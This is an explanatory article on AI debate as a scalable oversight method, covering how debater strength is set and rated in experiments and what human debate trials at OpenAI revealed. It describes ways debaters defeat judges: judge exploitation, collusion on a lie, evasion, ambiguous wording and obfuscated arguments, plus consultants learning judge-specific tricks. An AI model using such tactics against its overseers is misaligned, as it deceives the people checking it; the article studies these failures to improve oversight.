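# How Debater Strength Is Set and Measured in AI Debate Experiments

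## The debate setup and what a stronger debater means

AI debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI models, the debaters, argue over a question, and a judge, who is a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Proponents hope that a judge who could not find the truth alone can still tell which side has the better case. Many experiments since 2018 have varied how good the debaters are, because the case for debate depends on what happens as they improve.

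### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the debate method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. They started from a limit on human feedback. People can train a model by judging its behaviour as long as they recognise good behaviour when they see it, but some answers have flaws too subtle for them to notice. A second model could point out those flaws, but its criticism may also be wrong or dishonest, so the first model needs a chance to reply, and the critic a chance to answer the reply.

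In the debate game, two debaters see a question and each state an answer, though their answers may be the same. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. A judge then reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss. The debaters train by self-play, in which copies of one model debate each other many times and learn from the judge's verdicts, much as AlphaZero learned Go.

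In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, Bob answers Bali, and Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument on which each debater thought it could win, not a full comparison of the two places.

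The debate setup depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who lies is easy to beat, and self-play should train both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold for some questions and judges but not others.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect that debate lets a weak judge settle hard questions. Suppose the judge is a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm $H$. Alone, it can settle a question $q$ only by computing $H(q)$. With one debater supplying evidence $x$, it can settle any question of the form $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$. These questions make up the class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check. With an opponent who may respond with any $y$, the judge can settle questions of the form $\exists x\,\forall y.\,H(q,x,y)$, and each further turn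 adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit.

A debate about counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes lie below some very large number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

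The result assumes optimal play, so whether it holds in practice depends on how strong the debaters are. If Bob cannot tell which half is wrong, he will lose to a false total. The proof also sets no limit on how much computing the honest side needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) later gave protocols under which an honest debater with limited computing power still wins. The debaters also have to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Self-play keeps them matched because both sides run on the same weights.

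The paper's one reported experiment used handwritten digits instead of language. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of each image. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The lying debater had to declare its digit in advance; without this requirement, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%. Both debaters were untrained search programs that tried thousands of continuations against the judge before each move, so the experiment is better evidence about near-optimal play than about what training would produce.

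### One question in three designs

In the 2018 game, the debaters choose what to argue for, and neither has to lie. Experimenters often remove that choice by running an assigned-side debate, in which they fix one right answer and one wrong answer and tell each debater which to defend. Irving and colleagues also assigned sides in their digit experiment, reasoning that if the honest side can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy.

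*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) includes a transcript of such a debate. The debate is about who Teena is in a science-fiction story and what role she plays in the first two chapters. Debater A has the right answer, that she joins her neighbour Eddie on a prospecting hike, where they find no radioactivity and eat lunch. Debater B has to defend a wrong answer, that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike. Both debaters have the story in front of them. The human judge has not read it and sees only their arguments, with a mark on each quotation that matches the text exactly.

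Debater A opens with quotations about hiking, searching and sandwiches. Debater B quotes a genuine passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. In the second round, A points out that this passage comes from a dinner conversation after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. B calls the hike an educational journey and presents more of Eddie's physics explanations. A repeats that B has the timeline wrong, and B replies that the timing matters less than Teena's continuing education. The judge sides with A with 85% confidence.

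*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used consultancy, which has no opposing debater, as the baseline for debate. A single consultant argues for the right answer half of the time and for the wrong one the other half, and the judge can ask questions. A consultant assigned the isotope answer would quote the same genuine passage and have no reason to mention dinner. The judge could ask where the conversation took place, but would first have to think of the question. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward high ratings. A model trained this way might learn to sound right without being right, and a consultant assigned the wrong answer tries to do this deliberately.

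In proposer-critic debate, the proposer reads the question about Teena and writes its own answer instead of defending a fixed one. The critic responds, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. If the proposer wrongly says the isotope lesson happened on the hike, the critic can quote what the mother says at dinner. If the proposer is right, the critic's best move depends on the rules. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the two players opposed rewards. The judge votes eight times. The proposer receives the share $r$ of votes in its favour and the critic receives $1-r$, so the critic gains by persuading the judge that a correct answer is wrong.

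The matching baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends an answer it chose and no critic replies. Elasky and colleagues prefer it because requiring a consultant to defend an answer it would never have given can make the baseline artificially weak, and debate then looks better than it should.

### How debaters get ahead of the judge

Debate is useful only if the debaters have some advantage over the judge. In 2018, AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning, by showing them something the judge cannot see.

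The standard material for debate experiments is a reading test called *QuALITY*. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and write multiple-choice questions with four options. Some annotators had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a keyword, while others read the whole text. A question counted as hard if most of the annotators with 45 seconds got it wrong, and 3,360 of the 6,737 questions were hard. When new readers answered a sample of the hard questions with no time limit, their majority vote was right 89.1% of the time.

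Michael et al. and Khan et al. both took hard questions from this test, kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and hid the story from the judge. The stories were old science fiction, so outside knowledge seldom helped. In 91% of the debates that Michael et al. collected, the judge started within five percentage points of an even split. Khan et al.'s language-model judges got 48% right with no help and 92.5% with the story in view, which left debate a lot of room to improve their accuracy. On more familiar material, experimenters need to measure what the judge already believes. The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore account for these beliefs, to separate the effect of the debate from prior knowledge.

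Any honest quotation helps a judge who can't see the story, so part of debate's benefit may come from debaters supplying evidence rather than from one debater catching the other's errors. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens once the judge can see the passage. The setup also depends on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is true.

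The alternative is a capability gap, in which a larger model debates, a smaller one judges, and both see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the debater and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On their own, Pro solved 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles and Flash solved 12.5%. Their gaps were narrower on programming problems, where the debater in one pairing scored 73.7% and the judge 65.2%. Kenton and colleagues trained a debater that started slightly below its judge on mathematics problems and overtook it early in training.

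In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asks, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" How far a result generalizes depends on the answer, because a quotation can supply a fact the judge lacks, but a judge who cannot follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help.

### Three things called strength

A debater's strength can mean an advantage over the judge, but it can also mean knowledge of the subject, skill at winning or optimization pressure. An experiment can change one of the last three without changing the others.

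In another transcript from Khan and colleagues, a debater has the information it needs but argues poorly. The question is what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. He is looking for a source of protein, while the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. Both debaters have access to the dialogue. The debater arguing for the correct answer quotes Paul's line about meat in all three rounds but never finds a quotation that shows who is speaking. Its opponent attributes the narrator's line to Paul, and the judge picks the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

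Researchers measure a debater's persuasiveness by how often it wins the verdict, whichever side it defends. They can do this without knowing the correct answers, and they can use Elo ratings, as in chess, to compare many debaters on one scale.

Optimization pressure is how far selection or training has pushed a debater toward winning. More pressure usually brings more wins, but not necessarily through better arguments. Judge exploitation, which many papers call judge hacking, is winning through the judge's errors and biases instead of a better case. For example, language-model judges tend to favour longer arguments, which is one reason Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words a round. Two debaters may therefore have the same win rate even if one relies more on exploiting the judge.

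Experimenters set strength in these ways:

- They recruit skilled people, as Michael and colleagues did with members of New York University's debate team.
- They choose a more capable model.
- They rewrite the prompt, for example so that the model lists the flaws in its opponent's case before it writes.
- In best-of-N, they sample N arguments and keep the one that a scoring model rates most persuasive.
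- In preference training, they take pairs of arguments and adjust the model toward the one that a judge found more convincing.
- In reinforcement learning, the model debates many times and the judge's verdicts serve as its reward.

A more capable model usually both knows more and argues better, so either could explain a gain in judge accuracy. Best-of-N changes only which of the model's arguments reach the judge, not what the model knows.

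### What more skill might do

If the 2018 claim is right, skill at winning should help the side with the truth more than the side without it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives an example in which only the debaters can see a photograph. Alice says that a small rectangle on it contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim that the animal is a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to invent a new answer to every question, and each answer has to fit the picture, so a more skilful Alice will find one that doesn't fit sooner.

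The opposite prediction is that skill helps both sides mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues titled one section "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" and conceded that the idea resembles training for deception. They replied mostly that the obvious fixes made things worse, because if both debaters could earn a reward for seeming honest, they could collude on a consistent lie. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the related worry of whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. A dishonest debater might also make a case so tangled that its opponent cannot show where it fails, a problem researchers call obfuscated arguments.

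The disagreement can be tested with some arithmetic. When two copies of one model debate from assigned sides, judge accuracy is how often the copy on the true side wins. Skill that helps both sides equally leaves accuracy unchanged, so accuracy rises only if the true side gains more.

Consultancy has no such balance. Judge accuracy there is the average of how often the judge accepts a right answer and how often the judge rejects a wrong one. If a consultant persuaded the judge every time, those rates would be 100% and 0%, and judge accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. So comparing how judge accuracy changes in debate and consultancy as speakers become more persuasive is more informative than comparing the two at one level of skill.

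### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the true answer. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's own answers that are correct, whatever the judge decides. An assigned-side debate has no proposer accuracy, because the experimenter supplies the answers. The 2018 proposal is ultimately aimed at the model's own answers. Irving and colleagues wrote that after training, the user can take the opening answer without holding a debate. The verdicts matter because they supply the reward that shapes those answers.

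The two figures can diverge. If a proposer is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer has a judge accuracy of 75% but contributes nothing. If a critic then learns to win every debate, judge accuracy drops to 25%, even though the proposer's answers are the same. Elasky and colleagues therefore score their judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers. The judge who accepts every answer would score about 0.43 out of 1. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the verdicts correlate with the truth.

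When verdicts are used as rewards, the kind of error the judge makes also matters. Accepting a wrong answer reinforces the mistake, while rejecting a right one only leaves a good answer unrewarded, which Elasky and colleagues consider the lesser harm. Training with two equally accurate judges could therefore produce quite different proposers, so an experiment that measures only verdicts cannot show whether debate training would improve a model's answers.

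## How debaters are rated for persuasiveness

A debater's win rate against one opponent describes only that pair. To compare many debaters, researchers convert win rates into Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess.

### Win rate

In Khan and colleagues' definition, a match has two debaters, $D_1$ and $D_2$, a judge $J$, and $N$ questions with two candidate answers each. $D_1$ defends the first answer to every question and $D_2$ defends the second. $D_1$'s win rate is the fraction of the $N$ questions on which the judge picks the first answer.

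A debater can have an advantage because its assigned answer is easier to defend. Each pair therefore debates every question twice, swapping sides the second time, and researchers average each debater's two win rates. Suppose $D_1$ defends the right answers in the first round and wins 80% of the debates. In the second round, $D_2$ defends the right answers and wins 70%, so $D_1$ wins 30%. $D_1$'s average is 55%, which means it is only slightly more persuasive than $D_2$, and its lead in the first round came mostly from having the easier side.

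Khan and colleagues also showed the judge each finished debate twice, with answers A and B trading places, because language-model judges tend to favour an answer for its position on the page. In some cases GPT-4-Turbo, the OpenAI model that served as their main judge, reversed its verdict after the swap and was more than 98% confident both times. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found position bias, but judging both orders barely changed average accuracy. They concluded that putting the answers in random order is enough, which halves the number of judgements needed.

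Khan and colleagues recommend optimising debaters for win rate rather than judge accuracy, even when the true answers are available. Their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. If a model always did this, judge accuracy in self-play would be 100%, but the debate would be useless on any question where the model did not know which answer was wrong. Win rate penalises conceding, because a debater that concedes whenever it is assigned the wrong answer loses that half of its debates and cannot average above 50%.

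### From win rates to Elo ratings

A debater that wins 60% of its debates against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Elo ratings correct for this by giving each debater a number $E$ and assuming that the difference between two numbers determines the expected win rate:

$$\text{expected win rate of } D_1=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

If $D_1$ leads by 100 points, the exponent is $-100/400$, or $-0.25$. Since $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, $D_1$ should win with probability $1/1.56$, or 64%. This rises to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead, which is odds of ten to one. The divisor of 400 is a convention from chess.

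Khan and colleagues gave every debater a starting rating, then adjusted the ratings to minimize the sum of squared errors between predicted and actual win rates. They repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the ratings varied. TrueSkill, another rating system, ranked the debaters in the same order.

The fitted ratings also predict results between debaters that never faced each other. If X beats Y 64% of the time and Y beats Z 64% of the time, X is rated 200 points above Z and should beat it 76% of the time.

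### Correct-side and incorrect-side ratings

The overall rating averages over sides, so it cannot show whether a debater wins mainly when it defends the correct answer. Khan and colleagues therefore fitted two more ratings for each debater, $E^C$ for defending correct answers and $E^I$ for incorrect ones. When $D_1$ has the correct answer and $D_2$ the incorrect one, $D_1$'s expected win rate comes from the Elo formula with $E^C_1$ in place of $E_1$ and $E^I_2$ in place of $E_2$.

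In 2024, Kenton and colleagues fitted ratings by entering each of their five debaters as two players, one for each side, for a total of ten.

In a self-play match, both ratings belong to the same model, and the formula gives judge accuracy directly:

$$\text{judge accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}$$

The judge's expected accuracy depends on the gap between a debater's two ratings, not on how high they are. If the correct-side rating is 200 points above the incorrect-side rating, the judge should be right 76% of the time. Three invented debaters show how weakly persuasiveness and accuracy can be related.

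| Debater | Correct-side rating | Incorrect-side rating | Gap | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +100 | −100 | 200 | 76% |
| Y | +50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| Z | +200 | 0 | 200 | 76% |

X leads Y by 150 points and wins 70% of the time when it has the correct answer, but trails by 150 points and wins 30% of the time when Y has it. They therefore each win half their debates against each other and have the same overall rating, yet the judge is right 12 percentage points more often when X debates itself than when Y debates itself.

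Z is rated 100 points higher than X on both sides. It wins 85% of its debates against X when arguing for the correct answer and 36% when arguing for the incorrect one, an average of about 60%. If training turned X into Z, the model would become more persuasive but the judge would be no more accurate. Turning Y into X would make the judge more accurate and leave the overall rating unchanged.

The example also shows why overall ratings can make debaters look more alike than they are. A 100-point lead should mean a 64% win rate, but Z wins only 60% of debates, which corresponds to an overall lead of about 74 points. So many of these debates are decided by which side has the correct answer that the difference in skill has less effect on the overall win rate.

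Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose with overall rating, because the gap between the two side ratings widened as debaters became more persuasive. The formula does not guarantee that the gap will widen. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, all five debaters also did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage did not grow as consistently with overall rating.

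### How three tournaments produced their ratings

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from OpenAI and Anthropic models, mostly by varying how each model selected or revised its arguments. Testing all 190 possible pairs would have been expensive, so they ran a Swiss-style tournament, as in chess. They first ranked the debaters using smaller trials. In each round, every debater faced the closest-ranked opponent it had not yet met, the winner got a point, and the researchers re-sorted the list. They stopped after four rounds because they judged the ratings representative and a fifth round not worth the cost.

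The tournament had 40 matches, each covering 291 questions from both sides, for a total of about 23,000 debates. The points only determined who faced whom, and the ratings came from win rates in the matches. Swiss pairing devotes most matches to close contests, where the outcome is hardest to predict, but it left 150 of the 190 possible pairs without a match. The debaters in those pairs can be compared only indirectly, through matches with other debaters.

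In 2024 Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters: Google's Gemma 7B, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and a version of Pro 1.5 that picked the best of four arguments. Each debater gave only an opening argument, so the ratings do not measure how well it answers an opponent. The researchers sampled 512 debates across their question sets, about 51 for each of the ten pairs of debaters. A win rate from 51 debates has a standard error of about seven percentage points. They fitted the ratings by maximum likelihood, which finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable, because it handled small numbers of debates better than minimizing squared error did.

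Their formula also divides the rating difference by 500 instead of 400. A 100-point lead in their ratings therefore predicts a win rate of 61% instead of 64%, and equals an 80-point lead on the scale of Khan and colleagues. Comparing the two sets of ratings directly would overstate the differences between debaters in the 2024 study by 25%.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested whether one model improved during training. They saved copies of it at different stages, called checkpoints, and had every checkpoint debate every other in a round robin. The model was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained to give well-calibrated probabilities instead of verdicts.

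Arnesen and colleagues also counted wins differently from Khan and colleagues. The two checkpoints debate each question twice, switching sides, and the one with the higher average probability from the judge wins the question. Suppose the judge gives X a probability of 80% when X has the correct answer, and gives Y 75% when Y has it. X averages 52.5%, the mean of 80% and 25%, so X wins the question. Khan and colleagues would have counted one win each. Averaging removes the advantage of having the easier side, but it also means that even a small edge counts as a full win. If one debater has a small edge on most questions, the two debaters' ratings could therefore be much further apart under this rule.

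Arnesen and colleagues reported each rating only as the win rate it implies against an average debater in the tournament, which is easier to read. This implied win rate was 31% for the checkpoint from before the main debate training and 67% for the final one.

| | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Arnesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 20 variants of OpenAI and Anthropic models | 5, from Google and OpenAI | Checkpoints of one Llama 3 model |
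| Pairing | Swiss-style, 40 matches | 512 sampled pairings | Round robin |
| Turns for each debater | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Main judge | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.5 | GPT-4-Turbo, trained to judge |
| Reported as | Elo, scale constant 400 | Elo, scale constant 500 | Win rate against an average debater |

Later studies that train debaters by reinforcement learning use cross-play between checkpoints for the same purpose.

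### What a rating depends on

Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so researchers have to choose a reference point. Khan and colleagues set the rating of Anthropic's Claude 2.1, with no selection among its arguments, to zero. Their strongest setup for the human trials, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 arguments, had a rating of 141 across their language-model judges, so it should beat plain Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time.

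When a debater's score is measured against the tournament average, it depends on which other debaters are in the tournament. If Arnesen and colleagues had added enough weak checkpoints to lower the average by 100 points, the same final model would have scored 78% instead of 67%.

The choice of judge affects ratings even more. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same cross-play matches that GPT-4-Turbo had judged, and some debaters changed rank. Ratings also covered a wider range under the stronger judges, as one would expect if weak judges often guess. Suppose a careful judge gives one debater 76% of the verdicts, a lead of 200 points. A judge who decides half of the debates by coin toss and the rest as carefully would give that debater 63%, a lead of only 92 points.

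Ratings from language-model judges may not apply to human judges. Khan and colleagues showed human judges debates from two of their less persuasive debaters, a Claude 2.1 variant rated 79 and a GPT-3.5 variant rated −60. Given the 139-point difference, the Claude variant would be expected to win 69% of debates against the GPT-3.5 variant, but the two gave very similar results with the human judges. Khan and colleagues inferred that people and language models differ in what persuades them. They may be right, but this evidence is indirect because the human judges only saw each model debate itself. Two debaters can have quite different overall ratings and still produce the same judge accuracy, as X and Z do above.

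Arnesen and colleagues found much closer agreement between two language-model judges. They compared the debater checkpoints' win rates under the trained GPT-4-Turbo judge with those under GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model that they had not trained to judge, and found a correlation of 0.98. For models trained as consultants, which argue without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that the consultants had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against. The agreement for debaters is encouraging, but both judges came from OpenAI and the debaters were all checkpoints of one model, so it does not show that the judges would agree on debaters with very different styles.

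The questions and the rules also affect the ratings. In the 2024 tournament, Kenton and colleagues found larger differences between debaters when the judge could not see the source article than on questions where nothing was hidden. They suggest that a judge with no other source of information has to rely more on what the debaters write. Khan and colleagues tested the judge's preference for long arguments in a small tournament where Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. Longer arguments received higher ratings.

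### One number for many kinds of skill

A single rating assumes that skill is transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. This may not hold in debate. For example, one debater might pile up quotations, another might check every quotation against its context, and a third might tell a smooth story with few quotations. The checker might beat the quoter, the quoter might beat the storyteller, and the storyteller might beat the checker by giving it little to check.

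Suppose debater A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. All three get the same Elo rating, so Elo predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing and is wrong by 20 percentage points. To detect this error, a researcher would have to compare the ratings with the results of the individual matches.

The figures from Arnesen and colleagues allow a rough check of whether a single rating per debater predicts head-to-head results. The earliest checkpoint's 31% win rate against the average debater corresponds to a rating of −139, and the final checkpoint's 67% corresponds to +123. With a gap of 262 points, the final checkpoint should beat the earliest one 82% of the time, and they report 82.5%. If they counted that figure from the matches instead of deriving it from the ratings, a single rating describes these two checkpoints well. That would be expected, because checkpoints from the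 same training run probably differ more in skill than in style. A tournament of unrelated models is a harder test, but Swiss pairing leaves most of the relevant matches unplayed.

### Do judges favour their own family?

Language models that grade text sometimes rate their own text more highly. In a debate tournament, this could raise the rating of any debater that has the same base model as the judge, or even just the same developer. The problem can arise in cross-play matches but not in self-play, where both debaters are the same model and would benefit equally.

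The evidence for such a bias in debate ratings is weak. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues noticed that two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general capabilities would suggest, and speculated that the judges preferred debaters from their own family. But GPT-3.5 may be worse at arguing than at answering questions, and the tournament had no judge from outside Google to help distinguish these explanations. Family alone also cannot explain the ratings, because Gemma 7B did relatively better under Gemini Pro 1.0 than under Pro 1.5, and Google made all three models.

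Khan and colleagues had a better test, because judges from two companies assessed the same debates. If judges favour their own family, Claude 2.1 should rank Claude debaters higher and GPT debaters lower than GPT-4-Turbo does. The rankings changed with the judge, but Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own base model higher. With 20 debaters from a few models, they could have missed a small bias, but a large one seems unlikely, at least for those models.

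### From ratings to predictions about oversight

All of these ratings compare debaters with each other. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead used Elo to compare debaters with judges, and then tried to predict how well weak models could supervise much stronger ones. They treated debate as one of several games between a Guard, which tries to keep oversight working, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. In debate, the debaters are the Houdini and the judge is the Guard, who wins by picking the right answer.

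Each model gets one rating as a judge and another as a debater. A high debater rating here therefore means that the judge often picks the wrong answer, whereas in the other tournaments it means that the debater beats its opponents.

Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability. They measured ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They expected the relation to have three parts. Below some level of general ability $g_1$, a model cannot play the game at all, and its rating stays at a floor $b$. Between $g_1$ and a higher level $g_2$, the rating rises in a straight line. Above $g_2$ the model has mastered the game, and more ability does not help:

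$$\text{game rating}=b+\alpha\,\min\{\max(g-g_1,\,0),\;g_2-g_1\}$$

Here $g$ is the model's general ability, and the slope $\alpha$ is the number of game points it gains for each point of ability between the two levels. Where the data did not show one or both of the flat parts, the paper used a simpler line.

The debate experiments used 20 questions from each of four datasets, with three rounds per debate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but debater ratings stayed flat. Two of the other datasets gave similar results. On the fourth, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, judge performance and debater ratings were both mostly flat as model capability increased.

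Engels and colleagues call the flat debater line promising, because it suggests that a good judge can remain effective against very persuasive debaters. But the line also suggests, less encouragingly, that stronger debaters did not help the judge find the truth, though Khan and colleagues found that such debaters did help on their stories. If stronger debaters had helped here, the judge would have won more often against them and the line would have sloped downward. The gains in this experiment came from better judges, and making the debaters more capable had little effect either way.

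They then used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. If $G_j$ is the Guard's rating at step $j$ and $H_j$ is the Houdini's, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

$$p_{\text{win}}(n)=\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}$$

More steps make each gap in ability smaller but add more chances to fail. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues tried every number of steps from 1 to 20 and kept the best one. When the final model was 400 Chatbot Arena points above the first judge, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time.

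Debate's 51.7% success rate was by far the highest of the four games Engels and colleagues studied, but it is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. Engels and colleagues point out that the judge's even odds are why their estimate for debate levels off near 50% as the gap grows.

The estimate also extends well beyond the data. The models in the debate experiment ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points, so no judge faced a debater 400 points above itself. The calculation assumes that every model lies exactly on the fitted lines, that the lines never level off, and that a failure at one step does not make failure at the next more likely. Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of ability because it records which answers people like.

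Perhaps the most important assumption Engels and colleagues made was that the two debaters, ordinary models prompted to argue, would really oppose each other instead of colluding against the judge. They would have preferred to train the models to be adversarial, but many were proprietary and could not be fine-tuned. A debater trained against a particular judge might learn to exploit it, and the flat line for prompted models does not rule that out.

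## Studies with human debaters

Before language models could argue well, researchers used human debaters. A person who wants to win will invent tricks that a prompted model may never try, so these debates were an early test of whether the honest side keeps its advantage against a resourceful liar. In the first studies, the honest side often lost that advantage. A later study with experienced debaters had better results, but it also changed the rules, the judges and the baseline.

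### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup*, a 2020 progress report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Team members and paid contractors played the debaters, standing in for AI systems that know more than their judge. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a worse one by any means that worked.

The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The correct answer is that it stays the same. The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge and letting debaters quote from it, but they preferred physics because the judge has to cope with unfamiliar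 concepts as well as missing facts.

At first the debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online crowdworkers and compare their accuracy with baselines. They dropped this plan, partly because crowdworkers rush. But the debates also failed with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The team then aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They ran debates until the dishonest side found a way to win, changed the rules to block it, and tried again. Their evidence is therefore a list of ways debate failed, with no overall accuracy figure.

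In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could win by being evasive. When one honest debater asked whether uneven density in the ice would change the answer, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections had gone unanswered. Barnes and colleagues responded by making the debate recursive. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and then object to each other's claims. The next round covers only one of the disputed objections, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

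The 250-character limit made ambiguity more of a problem, because nobody can define every term in that space. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a melting iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and air together, whose displacement does not change, or only the remaining ice, whose displacement does increase. The debater could claim to have meant the ice alone if the opponent denied that displacement increases, and switch to the ice and air together if the opponent denied that the water would spill over.

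The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the answers to the judge. The copy has to say what "the iceberg" means before it knows which meaning will help its case. This would be easy with a saved model, but a person can't be copied, so the human debaters went back and replayed the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side, which required some good faith from both. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

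### Arguments too long to check

Even with these rules, a dishonest debater could use an argument that neither side fully understood. Barnes found this when she played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther, and she could not find the mistake when she switched to the honest side.

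Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (December 2020). An obfuscated argument is a long case for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The honest debater is sure the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Tests can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. At least one of these must be false, but neither debater can tell which without knowing something about the factors. So the honest debater picks one at random, and the dishonest debater splits that range in two again. Ten such splits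 divide the numbers into 1,024 ranges. At most two of them contain a factor, so the honest debater will almost certainly end up attacking a true claim. In the 2018 debate about counting primes, by contrast, Bob won because he could tell which half Alice had miscounted.

The judge cannot simply side with whoever says a long argument must contain an error, because honest arguments can be long too. In this example, the honest debater can offer a proof that the test for primes is reliable, and the dishonest debater can reply that the proof has a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in an honest proof will be right, but so will almost every step in a dishonest one. The judge would have to check so many steps to tell them apart that the debate would save no work.

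Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, since the honest debater could explain why finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. But they believed that similar arguments, harder to tell from honest ones, were possible for every physics question they had studied. In their recipe for such arguments, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has even odds of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to make the false answer easy to defend.

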